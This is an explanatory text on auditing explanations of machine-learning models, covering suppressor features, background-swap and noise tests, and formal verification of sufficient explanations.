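For *Scrutinizing XAI*, Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected blobs at the upper left and lower left, while a distracting pattern affected the upper left and upper right. Pixels at the upper right could therefore help a model only by cancelling the distraction. LIME and the shuffling methods scored only about 0.6 at separating informative pixels from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the Pattern method scored close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right than to the lower left, where the signal was undisturbed.

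*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the approach to nonlinear problems. It used 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each combination of four tasks and three backgrounds. Models had to classify T-shaped and L-shaped blocks, which in one task appeared at random positions and rotations. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so the pixels just outside a block reveal some of the noise inside it and can act as suppressors.

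The team tested 16 explanation methods on up to three types of model. Smoothed backgrounds usually led to worse scores than independent noise. The share of importance falling outside the blocks rose most clearly when the blocks moved and rotated. No method was best overall, and on two of the tasks with smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly all the explanation methods.

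In that comparison, the team changed both the correlation between pixels and the strength of the blocks. In the task with moving blocks, for example, the strength was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) used smaller images, kept the block strength fixed and gradually replaced independent noise with smoothed noise. Every existing method they tested got worse, which is better evidence that the correlation causes the problem.

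A heat map can score low on these benchmarks even if it accurately shows what the model used. The benchmarks count every background pixel as unimportant, so a map loses points for correctly showing that the model used one.

Highlighted pixels may also have little to do with what the model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset, with a watermark on 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The first group of networks clearly relied on the watermark, since their performance score fell from 92 to 79 (chance is 50) when it no longer went with dogs. Yet five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in test photographs whichever way the networks had been trained. The watermark's presence in the photograph explained more than 45 percent of the variation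 in the importance given to that area, while the training condition explained at most 3 percent. Even the networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on marked photographs, so the mark had some influence on them. But an auditor can't conclude from a highlighted area that the model learned to use the feature there, whether as evidence or as a suppressor.

### The case for naming it

An auditor who wants to know what can change the output needs to know about x2. If the sensor that measures x2 fails and reports zero, the output jumps from 3 to 5. Similarly, a patient who misreports breakfast can change the diagnosis without changing the glucose reading. An explanation that names only x1, or only the glucose reading, is incomplete because it omits the source of such errors.

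*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) defends this standard for explanations of a particular model and compares the two kinds of Shapley values in the table above. Drawing missing features independently guarantees a score of zero for any feature that the model ignores, whereas estimating them from the known features can give such a feature a nonzero score. For example, body mass index received a nonzero score in a model that predicted deaths within five years, although it wasn't an input, because it is correlated with features that were.

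They then trained a model to predict loan defaults and used each kind of Shapley value to rank the features for every applicant. They reset up to ten features to their average values, in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking used Shapley values computed by drawing missing features independently, so these values better identified which features change the model's prediction.

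The result reversed when the goal was to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. A model that uses only a few features may pick one of several correlated genes and ignore the others. Shapley values that respect the correlations spread the credit among these genes, and their ranking recovered more of the 40.

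Independent replacement can produce combinations of features that never occur. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas and colleagues reject it in risk management for this reason, while Janzing and colleagues recommend it for almost every purpose. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) points out that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves in hypothetical cases, including unrealistic ones. This seems right for an auditor worried about faulty sensors or false reports, which can produce unrealistic combinations.

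### Removing suppressors from an explanation

Gjølbye and colleagues developed PatternLocal to extend the Pattern method to nonlinear models. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, using LIME or a similar method.
2. Apply the approximation to the training examples, giving more weight to those close to the input.
3. Score each feature by how strongly it varies together with the approximation's output.

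One example has three features, x1 = s₁ + d, x2 = s₂ − d and x3 = d, where d is a disturbance. The class depends on the sign of s₁ × s₂, and the best model calculates (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which removes d. If s₁ = 3, s₂ = 1 and d = 2, the features are 5, −1 and 2, and the model's score is 3 × 1 = 3. The local linear weights are 1, 3 and 2. PatternLocal keeps the 1 to 3 ratio between x1 and x2 and gives x3 zero.

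Setting x3 to 0 changes the score to 5 × (−1) = −5 and reverses the decision, but x3 gets the same zero as a feature that the model ignores. An auditor would therefore miss that the decision depends on x3.

x3's score of exactly zero also depends on assuming that the features are as correlated near the input as they are across the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood that correlation weakens, and x3 regains some of its score.

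On the block images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in most of the nonlinear tests. The exception was moving blocks on smoothed backgrounds, where edge detectors did as well or better. PatternLocal was also the only method whose performance stayed stable when a test gradually increased the smoothed noise.

Results on brain scans with artificial lesions were mixed. The table gives the average distance between the highlighted areas and the lesions, as a fraction of the largest possible distance, so lower is better. The last two columns include only areas with an importance above 0.9.

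| Method | Distance, all areas | Distance, top areas | Importance outside lesions, top areas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 83 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 54 |

PatternLocal's top areas were closest to the lesions, but most of their importance still fell outside, partly because it scored whole patches of the scan, which didn't match the lesions' outlines. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned the methods' settings using images with known answers, which an auditor of a real model rarely has. PatternLocal also needs representative training data, preferably images that line up with one another, as medical scans often do.

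### Two questions, and what remains in dispute

Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to learn about a disease cares about association with the target, while someone checking the model cares about influence on its output. Haufe and colleagues accept that no single explanation can serve every purpose, and give the example of a developer who wants a list of all the features a model uses. Wilming and colleagues suggested in *Scrutinizing XAI* that one could highlight only features that meet both criteria. That would be a mistake for an auditor, because it removes the suppressors. It is more useful to run both kinds of method and compare the results, since a feature with influence but no association may be a suppressor.

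A feature that shows no association with the outcome on its own may also help determine it in combination with another feature. For example, two switches may control a lamp, with either able to turn it on or off. If both are set at random, knowing the position of one doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both positions is enough to tell. If we tested each feature separately for association, we would rule out both switches. Clark and colleagues met this problem in *XAI-TRIS*, where one task depended on whether two blocks were both lighter or both darker than the background, and they counted the blocks as important "by construction".

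Considering features jointly gives the switches credit, but it also credits the suppressors again, because x2 becomes informative once x1 is known. Martin and Haufe conclude that separating the two cases requires knowledge of what causes what. Their method measures a feature's association with the target while forcing the other features to chosen values. Forcing the glucose level breaks its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a score of zero, while each switch still matters when the other is set. But the method needs a correct causal diagram, which data alone usually can't provide.

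The choice matters most when the suppressor is a protected attribute such as sex or race. Suppose two groups of applicants have the same average ability, but a test understates one group's ability by 5 points, and a hiring model adds 5 points to that group's results. Group membership is then a suppressor. An explanation that omits it hides the fact that applicants from different groups get different scores for the same test result, but mentioning it without saying that it corrects a biased test suggests that the model favours one group. An auditor therefore needs to know both that the model uses group membership and that doing so corrects the test. Confirming the correction requires evidence from outside the model, such as how well people from each group perform once hired.

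## What happens when an auditor changes only what lies outside?

The most direct way to check an explanation for omissions is to keep the highlighted region unchanged, replace the rest of the input and run the model again. If the output stays the same, a different replacement might still have changed it, so the auditor has to try several.

### The procedure

The test has six steps.

1. Fix the highlighted region. Choose the cutoff before running the test, and check afterwards that no pixel or value inside the region has changed.
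2. Replace everything outside it. For a photograph, the replacement could be a plain colour or the background of another photograph. For a loan application, it could be another applicant's values.
3. Record the score and the decision before and after, and note whether the score rose or fell.
4. Repeat with several replacements, including some that seem likely to raise the score and some that seem likely to lower it.
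5. Change the outside features one at a time and in groups, as well as all at once.
6. Run a control of equal size. If replacing the branch changes the "goldfinch" score, replace a patch of plain sky with the same number of pixels in the same way. If the score changes just as much, the cause may be the editing and not the branch.

Dembinsky and colleagues found no standard protocol for evaluating explanations, so an auditor should report the cutoff, the replacements and the control along with the result.

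In the lending example, the explanation names only income, and the auditor holds it at 1 while changing the debt.

| Debt | Calculation | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 / (1 + 0) | 10 | approve |
| 0.5 | 10 / (1 + 0.5) | 6.67 | approve |
| 1 (actual) | 10 / (1 + 1) | 5 | approve |
| 1.5 | 10 / (1 + 1.5) | 4 | approve |
| 2 | 10 / (1 + 2) | 3.33 | refuse |

As before, setting the debt to zero doubles the score without changing the decision. Setting it to 2 changes the decision too, which shows that the debt influences both. The decision changes just above 1.5, where the score drops below 4. An auditor who can't see the formula can narrow down that point by trying 2, then 1.5, then 1.75 and so on, but this works only if the score keeps moving in one direction as the debt grows.

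### One feature at a time, or all together

Changing one part of an input at a time misses redundant influence. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Given an invented emergency note about a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, one model returned a probability of 0.987 that he needed immediate care. Deleting any single word changed this by less than 0.01, because the remaining signs of a stroke were enough. A ranking based on single deletions put "glasses", from a sentence about the patient's reading glasses, in third place and left "slurred" out of the top five. Shapley values, calculated on the log-odds scale from many combinations of deleted words, ranked "droop", "slurred" and "sudden" highest.

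When a model is very confident, an auditor should record the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), as well as the probability *p*, because probabilities near 1 barely change even when the evidence behind them weakens a lot. For example, a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

Delaunay also planted rules with known answers, such as an instruction to classify a note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. When the note contained both, only 64 percent of the words ranked highest by single deletions were code words, compared with at least 97 percent for Shapley values.

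Testing combinations takes a lot of computation. With 20 outside features, there are 20 single changes, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. Delaunay sampled up to 512 combinations per text, which took 13 to 54 seconds on the faster models and almost five minutes on a slower one. Replacing everything outside the region at once takes little computation and detects features that can substitute for each other, but it can miss features whose effects cancel out, as can a sum of attribution scores.

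For a suspicious pair of features, four queries are enough to measure how they combine:

interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first only) − *v*(second only) + *v*(neither)

Here *v* is the model's output when only those features are present. In the planted rules, a negative result meant that either code word was enough, and a positive result meant that the model needed both. The sign was right in 98 to 100 percent of cases. If a goldfinch's head and wing each produce the full score of 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. But the lending example also gives a negative number, 5 − 10 − 0 + 0 = −5, even though debt can't substitute for income. The auditor can't tell redundancy from suppression by the sign alone and has to look at the four outputs.

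### Swapping backgrounds

The best-known test of this kind for photographs dates from 2020. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9, a collection with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and 450 test photographs in each. They used software to cut out the main object and paste it onto other backgrounds, so the object plays the part of the highlighted region. Three of the versions are:

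- Mixed-Same, with a background from another photograph of the same class
- Mixed-Rand, with a background from a randomly chosen class
- Mixed-Next, with a background that always comes from one particular wrong class.

Their main measure is the background gap, which is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Both versions are made by cutting and pasting, so damage from the editing should affect both accuracies about equally.

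The results for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, show why this control matters. Its accuracy was 96.2 percent on the original photographs, 82.3 percent on Mixed-Same and 76.3 percent on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy fell about 14 points even when the new background came from the right class, so comparing only the originals with Mixed-Rand would wrongly attribute the whole loss of almost 20 points to mismatched backgrounds. Pasting may have caused the 14-point loss, or the network may have relied on details of the original backgrounds, and the test can't separate the two.

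The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on photographs from the nine broad classes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or its larger number of photographs explained the difference, and found no evidence for either.

Testing with random backgrounds understates how much a background can change a network's answer. For 87.5 percent of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. Their search used only backgrounds from real photographs, unlike the attacks on prototype boxes. The most powerful insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52 percent of the objects that weren't insects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often. So an auditor who tries only two or three backgrounds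 will probably miss the ones with the largest effect.

The backgrounds were also a driving influence. When tiles of background covered the object, the networks trained on the nine classes still named the right class 42 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Xiao and colleagues estimate that the network needed the background in about 35 percent of the test photographs, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. The pasting may again have caused some of those failures, because this estimate doesn't use Mixed-Same as a control.

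Training on Mixed-Rand photographs reduced dependence on the background. Accuracy on Mixed-Rand rose by 17.3 points, and accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets that kept the object. Accuracy fell on ordinary photographs, where the background is often a useful clue.

### Where current models stand

Image models have improved greatly since 2020, but many still depend on backgrounds. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) compares three image encoders trained on captioned pictures. Each has a simple classifier on top, trained on unedited photographs to recognize the nine classes. The gaps in the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

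| Encoder | Original (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 96.0 | 89.4 | 77.3 | 12.1 |
| SigLIP | 96.4 | 89.4 | 78.4 | 11.1 |
| LeVLJEPA | 97.0 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.3 |

The improvement is small relative to the most comparable networks from 2020, which were trained on the nine classes and had gaps starting at about 13 points. The ranking also depends on which images serve as the baseline. LeVLJEPA lost the least accuracy between the original photographs and Mixed-Rand, but SigLIP had a slightly smaller gap when Mixed-Same was the baseline.

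More advanced training doesn't reliably help. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found larger gaps in transformers with DINOv2-style pretraining than in standard convolutional networks. The paper's own design reduced the gap to 2.4 points by finding the object first and hiding the background from the stage that classifies it. Hiding the background later was less effective. On photographs of birds with replaced backgrounds, networks that mask the background only after their layers have mixed information from across the image levelled off at about 76 percent, even with a perfect outline of the bird, while the two-stage network reached 86.2 percent.

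Reliance on the background often depends more on the class being identified than on the model. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports tests of many versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text, on 33,000 images with varied backgrounds. Classes that depended strongly on the background in one version usually did so in the others. One exception was a class whose relative loss of accuracy was about 20 percent in one version and 80 percent in another, so an auditor can't assume that a result from one model holds for a similar one.

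Chatbots that accept pictures have a related weakness. They often confuse an object's colour with the colour around it, as *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found in tests that included a single printed character on a coloured background. Encoders such as CLIP may be fixable with little data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports that their internal representation of a picture is close to the sum of an object part and a background part. The paper uses this to train encoders on synthetic pictures until the background part has little effect, and about 50 cut-out objects are enough to get most of the benefit.

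Two papers refine the test. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) pairs Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand pictures only if they contain the same object at the same place and size, then repeats the comparison with a neutral background in case the result depends on one particular replacement. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) tracks the probability of the right class, which can reveal a change too small to alter the answer. It examines 24 ready-made classifiers and 48 that the researchers trained on four versions of ImageNet-9 to depend on backgrounds to different degrees. An auditor could use such models to check the test, since a test that can't distinguish a network trained on random backgrounds from one trained on natural backgrounds is unlikely to detect anything subtler.

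### Adding noise to one region

A new background removes one set of clues and brings in another. Random noise weakens the clues that are already there. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, collected outlines of the main object in about 26,000 photographs from ten classes and added noise to one side of the outline at a time:

noisy foreground = clip(*x* + *n* ⊙ *m*)

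noisy background = clip(*x* + *n* ⊙ (1 − *m*))

- *x* is the photograph, with pixel values between 0 and 1.
- *m* is the mask, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.
- *n* is the noise, drawn separately for each pixel from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
- ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so the noise affects only one region.
- "clip" moves any value below 0 or above 1 back to that limit.

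They used seven noise levels, from σ = 30/255 to 210/255, and ten random draws per level for each of about 5,000 test photographs. That makes 350,000 trials for each model. They summarized the results as relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS:

RFS = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

Here *a*_bg is the accuracy with a noisy background, *a*_fg is the accuracy with a noisy foreground, and *ā* is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest difference possible with that average. If accuracy is 80 percent with a noisy background and 60 percent with a noisy foreground, the average is 70 percent. The largest possible difference is then 60 points (between 100 and 40 percent), so RFS is 20/60, or 0.33.

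Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but the reverse was true for some photographs, and often for those of ships. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary ones did, which surprised the researchers. RFS rose with the noise level in transformers but stayed about the same in convolutional networks. The same noise per pixel adds more total noise to a larger region, so the team repeated the analysis with the total held equal and got similar results.

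RFS alone is a poor measure of outside influence. It is zero if adding noise to either region cuts accuracy from 95 to 60 percent, and also if it has no effect. To learn whether the background matters, an auditor should compare *a*_bg with accuracy on clean photographs.

Moayeri and colleagues compared Grad-CAM heat maps with the same outlines. On average, the maps overlapped the objects about equally in all the models, even though RFS differed widely, so the maps did not show differences that the noise test did. The maps were more useful for finding individual problems. Sorting the photographs by how little the map emphasised the object over the background turned up ships where the models relied on water and coastlines, and birds where they relied on twigs and branches.

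### Features that an explanation ranks last

The same test applies to tables of numbers. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses metamorphic testing, a software-testing technique for cases where nobody knows the correct output. The technique checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected. For example, if an explanation gives a feature a score close to zero, changing that feature should hardly affect the prediction or the explanation.

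They tested SHAP and LIME on a dataset of Californian house prices with 8 features and a dataset of red wine ratings with 11. They trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those with an error within 15 percent of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They then changed features in 50 test cases.

| Result | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
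| "Irrelevant" features whose change still had an effect (%) | 33 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| Cases where changing the top feature did not move the prediction more than changing the bottom one (%) | 6 | 6 | 26 | 20 |

Spieker and colleagues warn against reading the first row as the explainers' error rate. Every feature in a small dataset may matter somewhat, but one must still rank last. A usually unimportant feature may also matter for certain inputs, in combination with others. The figures depend on the size of the change, which the researchers chose after preliminary experiments without fully studying the alternatives, and some of the changed inputs may be unrealistic. The first row also counts cases where only the explanation changed, so the share of features that moved the prediction may be smaller. The second row avoids that problem. For about a quarter of the wines, someone who trusted SHAP's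 ranking would have dismissed a feature that mattered at least as much to the prediction as the top-ranked one.

Language models can name the features behind their own decisions, and an auditor can test such a list in the same way. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) gave models two tasks. In the first, the model matched each of 100 invented clients, described by 18 features, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of 100 invented prompts from 1 to 5, and each prompt contained three or four risky passages. Each time, the model also named the three features that had influenced it most. The study counts eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, although four of these are GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning.

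The researchers then gave each feature two scores, each based on three trials. The necessity score is the share of trials in which changing that feature alone changed the decision. The sufficiency score is the share in which the decision stayed the same when they kept that feature and removed the other changeable ones. The table shows how often at least one feature the model hadn't named scored higher than the lowest-scoring feature it had named.

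| Task | By necessity (%) | By sufficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an advisor | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 25.8 | 8.9 |

The figures for the advisor task are high partly because it has 15 unnamed features, any of which could outscore the weakest named one. With three trials, a feature can score only 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, so some of the 15 will score high by chance. The three named features averaged 0.584 for necessity, and the three highest-scoring unnamed ones averaged 0.561. Even so, the lists of three clearly left out features that could change the choice of advisor. Omissions were less common with more reasoning. By the sufficiency score, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger feature in 76 percent of advisor responses without reasoning and in 40 percent at the highest reasoning setting.

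The kind of replacement changed the results considerably. The top-named risky passage had a necessity score of 0.706 when Pawar and colleagues swapped it for one from a contrasting category, but 0.311 when they used another passage from the same category. The two scores measure different things because only the first swap removes that kind of risk from the prompt. Neither score reflects the size of a change, so a risk rating that moves from 4 to 5 counts as much as one that moves from 1 to 5.

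### Replacements that could never occur

A model may react to a grey patch itself rather than to the loss of what was there, and the same problem arises with text. Delaunay deleted words, and found that replacing them with a placeholder instead gave less faithful rankings, probably because the placeholder was absent from some of the models' training data.

Tables add another difficulty because their columns are often correlated. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often artificial changes produce implausible records. In a dataset of cell nuclei from breast tissue, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added random noise to each separately, 66.4 percent of the new records were outliers by a standard that flags about 10 percent of real ones. Noise that preserved the correlation reduced this to 11.7 percent. For radius and texture,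 which are only weakly correlated, the two kinds of noise did equally well.

Noise that preserves correlations between features can still produce impossible values. In US census records, adding noise to each feature separately produced impossible records 72.9 percent of the time, and noise that preserved the correlations produced them 73.2 percent of the time. Most of these records had a negative capital gain or capital loss. Both amounts are zero for many people, and noise makes a zero negative half of the time, so at least one becomes negative in 1 − ½ × ½ = 75 percent of such cases.

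Burger avoided impossible values entirely by drawing whole records from the 150 most similar people in the training data. But substituting a whole record can also change the highlighted features, which an auditor has to keep fixed. The auditor therefore needs records that match the original on those features and differ elsewhere, and fewer records match as more features are highlighted.

Even with unlimited data, a test that uses only realistic inputs can miss influence from outside the highlighted region. Suppose an explanation highlights the radius of a nucleus and omits the perimeter. The perimeter hardly varies among real nuclei with the same radius, so a realistic test can't show whether the model uses it. An unrealistic test, which pairs the radius with an impossible perimeter, can detect that use, but the model may not treat real nuclei the same way. An auditor can run both tests.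 If only the unrealistic one changes the output, the omission matters mainly where faulty or false data could reach the model.

Other remedies have costs of their own.

| Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use a background of the same class as a control | Someone has to label and cut out many objects |
| Let a generative model fill the gap with natural text or scenery | It takes more computation, repeated runs can differ, and the new material may contain evidence of its own |
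| Train the classifier on partly masked inputs, so that gaps are familiar | The auditor then tests a different model |

Random replacements also vary from draw to draw. When Burger drew a second sample the same way as the first, LIME's top-ranked feature changed in 8 percent of cases. An auditor should measure this variation first and count only larger effects as evidence of outside influence.

### When several regions are each enough

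A highlighted region can pass a masking test even though the model would have given the same answer without it. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest sets of pixels that were enough for a confident answer. Their algorithm starts with the whole image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the model's confidence least. They applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and masked pixels until 5 percent remained, about 51 in each photograph. As a control, they kept a random 5 percent instead.

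| Network | Whole image (%) | Selected 5% of pixels (%) | Random 5% of pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 |

The figures are the networks' accuracy, and guessing would give 10 percent. The networks were slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the whole photographs. The masking test would therefore accept these scattered pixels as a good explanation, even though four people who tried to classify such images were right only 19 percent of the time.

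A second search algorithm found different pixels, often near the edges of the image, that were just as sufficient. The selected pixels also did not carry over to other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8 percent accuracy, but another ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, reached only 25.8 percent on them.

Carter and colleagues found the same pattern in larger photographs. On average, 9 percent of the image was enough for a network trained on ImageNet to be at least 90 percent confident. For a picture of a pizza, the sufficient pixels lay mainly on the plate and the table. If the pizza alone would also have been enough, an explanation that outlined either the pizza or the plate and table would pass the masking test, and the test would not reveal the other region.

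New networks trained only on the selected pixels were almost as accurate as networks trained on whole photographs, and Carter and colleagues take this as proof that the pixels contain a real signal. But the algorithm used a trained network's answer to choose those pixels, so their arrangement may have revealed the class. Randomly chosen pixels don't depend on a network's answer, and networks trained on them still reached 50 to 54 percent accuracy, so a small sample of a photograph contains some real information about its class.

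Averaging the outputs of several networks made the sufficient sets larger, perhaps because a set then has to be sufficient for networks that rely on different features. When a small region passes the test, the result is therefore somewhat more informative, but the test requires running every network in the group.

An auditor can search directly for other sufficient regions. If the model still answers "goldfinch" when everything except the bird's head is masked, the auditor can then mask the head and test the rest of the photograph. If the answer is still "goldfinch", the auditor can search the remaining pixels for another sufficient region, mask that too, and repeat until the answer changes. The first search might find the wing, and the second might find the branch.

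## How sure can an auditor be that nothing outside matters?

Swapping backgrounds and searching for other sufficient regions can uncover an outside influence, but they can't rule one out, because some replacement always remains untried. How close an auditor can get depends mainly on access to the model. A regulator may have the model and all its parameters, while a customer can often only send inputs and read the answers. A group of rejected applicants may have only the decisions they received and the accompanying explanations.

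### Proof with the full model

With the parameters, an auditor can treat sufficiency as a mathematical statement and try to prove it. A provably sufficient explanation, or abductive explanation, is a set of features *S* such that

class(*x′*) = class(*x*) for every permitted *x′* that agrees with *x* on *S*.

Here *x* is the actual input, and "permitted" means within a range stated in advance. In *Slice and Explain*, Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) give the example of a 30-year-old loan applicant with a job, an income of 5,000 and a good loan history. If the job and the loan history form a provably sufficient explanation, the network approves every applicant who has both, whatever their income and age.

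All the features together are trivially sufficient, so researchers usually look for a minimal set, which stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

1. Start with every feature fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it can take any value in its range.
3. Ask a verifier, a program that reasons about the network's calculations, whether any combination of values for the freed features changes the decision.
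4. If the verifier proves that none does, leave the feature free. If it finds such a combination, called a counterexample, fix the feature again.
5. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

In the lending example, the applicant has an income of 1 and a debt of 1, and the lender approves scores of 4 or more. Suppose the debt can range from 0 to 1.4. The score falls as the debt grows, so the lowest possible score is 10 / (1 + 1.4) = 4.17. This proves "approve" for every debt in the range, including untested values, so the algorithm frees the debt. If the income can drop to 0, the algorithm can't free it as well, so the explanation is income alone. The proof works for any upper limit on the debt up to 1.5. If the limit is 2, the verifier finds a counterexample, and the debt has to stay in the explanation.

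An auditor who already has an explanation to check can skip the loop. They fix the highlighted region, free everything else and run the verifier once. This query can be very hard to solve, because the difficulty grows with the number of freed features.

The loop's result also depends on the order in which it tries the features. If a goldfinch's head and wing are each enough for the classifier, the loop keeps whichever one it tries to free second. Either resulting explanation is minimal and provably sufficient, so a proof of sufficiency doesn't rule out redundant influence from outside the highlighted region.

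The algorithm also can't save time by testing each feature separately and freeing all those that pass. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the correct class leads a rival by 10 points, and changes to three features can reduce that lead by at most 2, 7 and 3 points respectively. Freeing any one of them is safe, but freeing all three could reduce the lead by 12 points. Their method adds up these worst cases for every rival class and frees as many features as it can while keeping each total below the lead over that rival.

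### How a verifier works

A verifier can't try every value, so it calculates bounds. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a toy network with three inputs between 0 and 1. The explanation fixes the second and third inputs at 1 and lets the first vary. A neuron that computes 2*x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *x*₃ must then lie between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through to the output gives 15 to 22 for class 1 and 46 to 55 for class 2. The ranges don't overlap, so the network predicts class 2 whatever the first input is.

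Bounds calculated this way can be too wide. If part of a network computes the debt minus itself, and the debt lies between 0 and 1, simple range arithmetic gives −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Treating debts below and above 0.5 as separate cases narrows the range to −0.5 to 0.5, and more cases narrow it further. For images, verifiers usually split on the network's neurons instead. A common type of neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs, and the verifier handles the two possibilities separately. Each split can double the number of cases. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

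### What recent methods can prove

Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs ranges that always contain the original network's outputs, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the algorithm checks whether the counterexample works on the original network. If it doesn't, it splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. On average, this cut the time per image from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, and from about six and a half hours to under three for traffic signs.

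De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, reuse the cases from one verifier query in the next. They also look for counterexamples close to the most promising input from the previous search. The table shows the progress of such methods. The permitted change is the most that any freed pixel's value may change, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

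| Method and images | Parameters (approximate) | Permitted change | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boumazouza and colleagues, digits | a few thousand | 0.05 | 114 of 784 | 34 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, digits | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 204 of 784 | limit of 100 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, traffic signs | 0.6 million | 0.01 | 231 of 1,024 | limit of 10,000 seconds |
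| Bassan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4.2 million | 0.001 | 308 of 1,024 | limit of 1,000 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.2 million | 0.063 | 733 of 1,024 | 109 minutes |

The networks and the permitted changes differ between rows, so the rows aren't a ranking. De Palma and colleagues used networks that other researchers had trained to resist small changes, which makes proofs easier. Their last figure is an average over only three images.

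Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a small residual network, a design in which some connections skip layers. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. The main stage of their method freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes per image, though they report an average of 241 for the complete procedure. Because the method relies on loose bounds, some of the pixels it kept fixed may not matter.

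Explanations based on sampling rarely pass these proofs. Bassan and colleagues checked two such methods on 100 images per dataset: Anchors, which looks for conditions under which the decision almost always stays the same, and SIS, an earlier version of Carter and colleagues' masking search.

| Method | Digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) | Traffic signs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors explanations that were sufficient | 25 | 3 | 17 |
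| SIS explanations that were sufficient | 22 | 0 | 6 |

The CIFAR-10 network was unusually easy to mislead, so the researchers allowed only the smallest changes to the pixels outside each explanation. Most of these explanations still failed.

For tabular data with few columns, a verifier can often let each free feature take any value in its full range. Queiroz and colleagues do this by turning the network into linear constraints with an on-off variable for each neuron. They split a feature's range in half and simplify the network separately for each half. This reduced the time for deeper networks by over 40 percent on some datasets, but for small networks the extra work often outweighed the time saved. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends full-range explanations to deeper networks, including convolutional ones.

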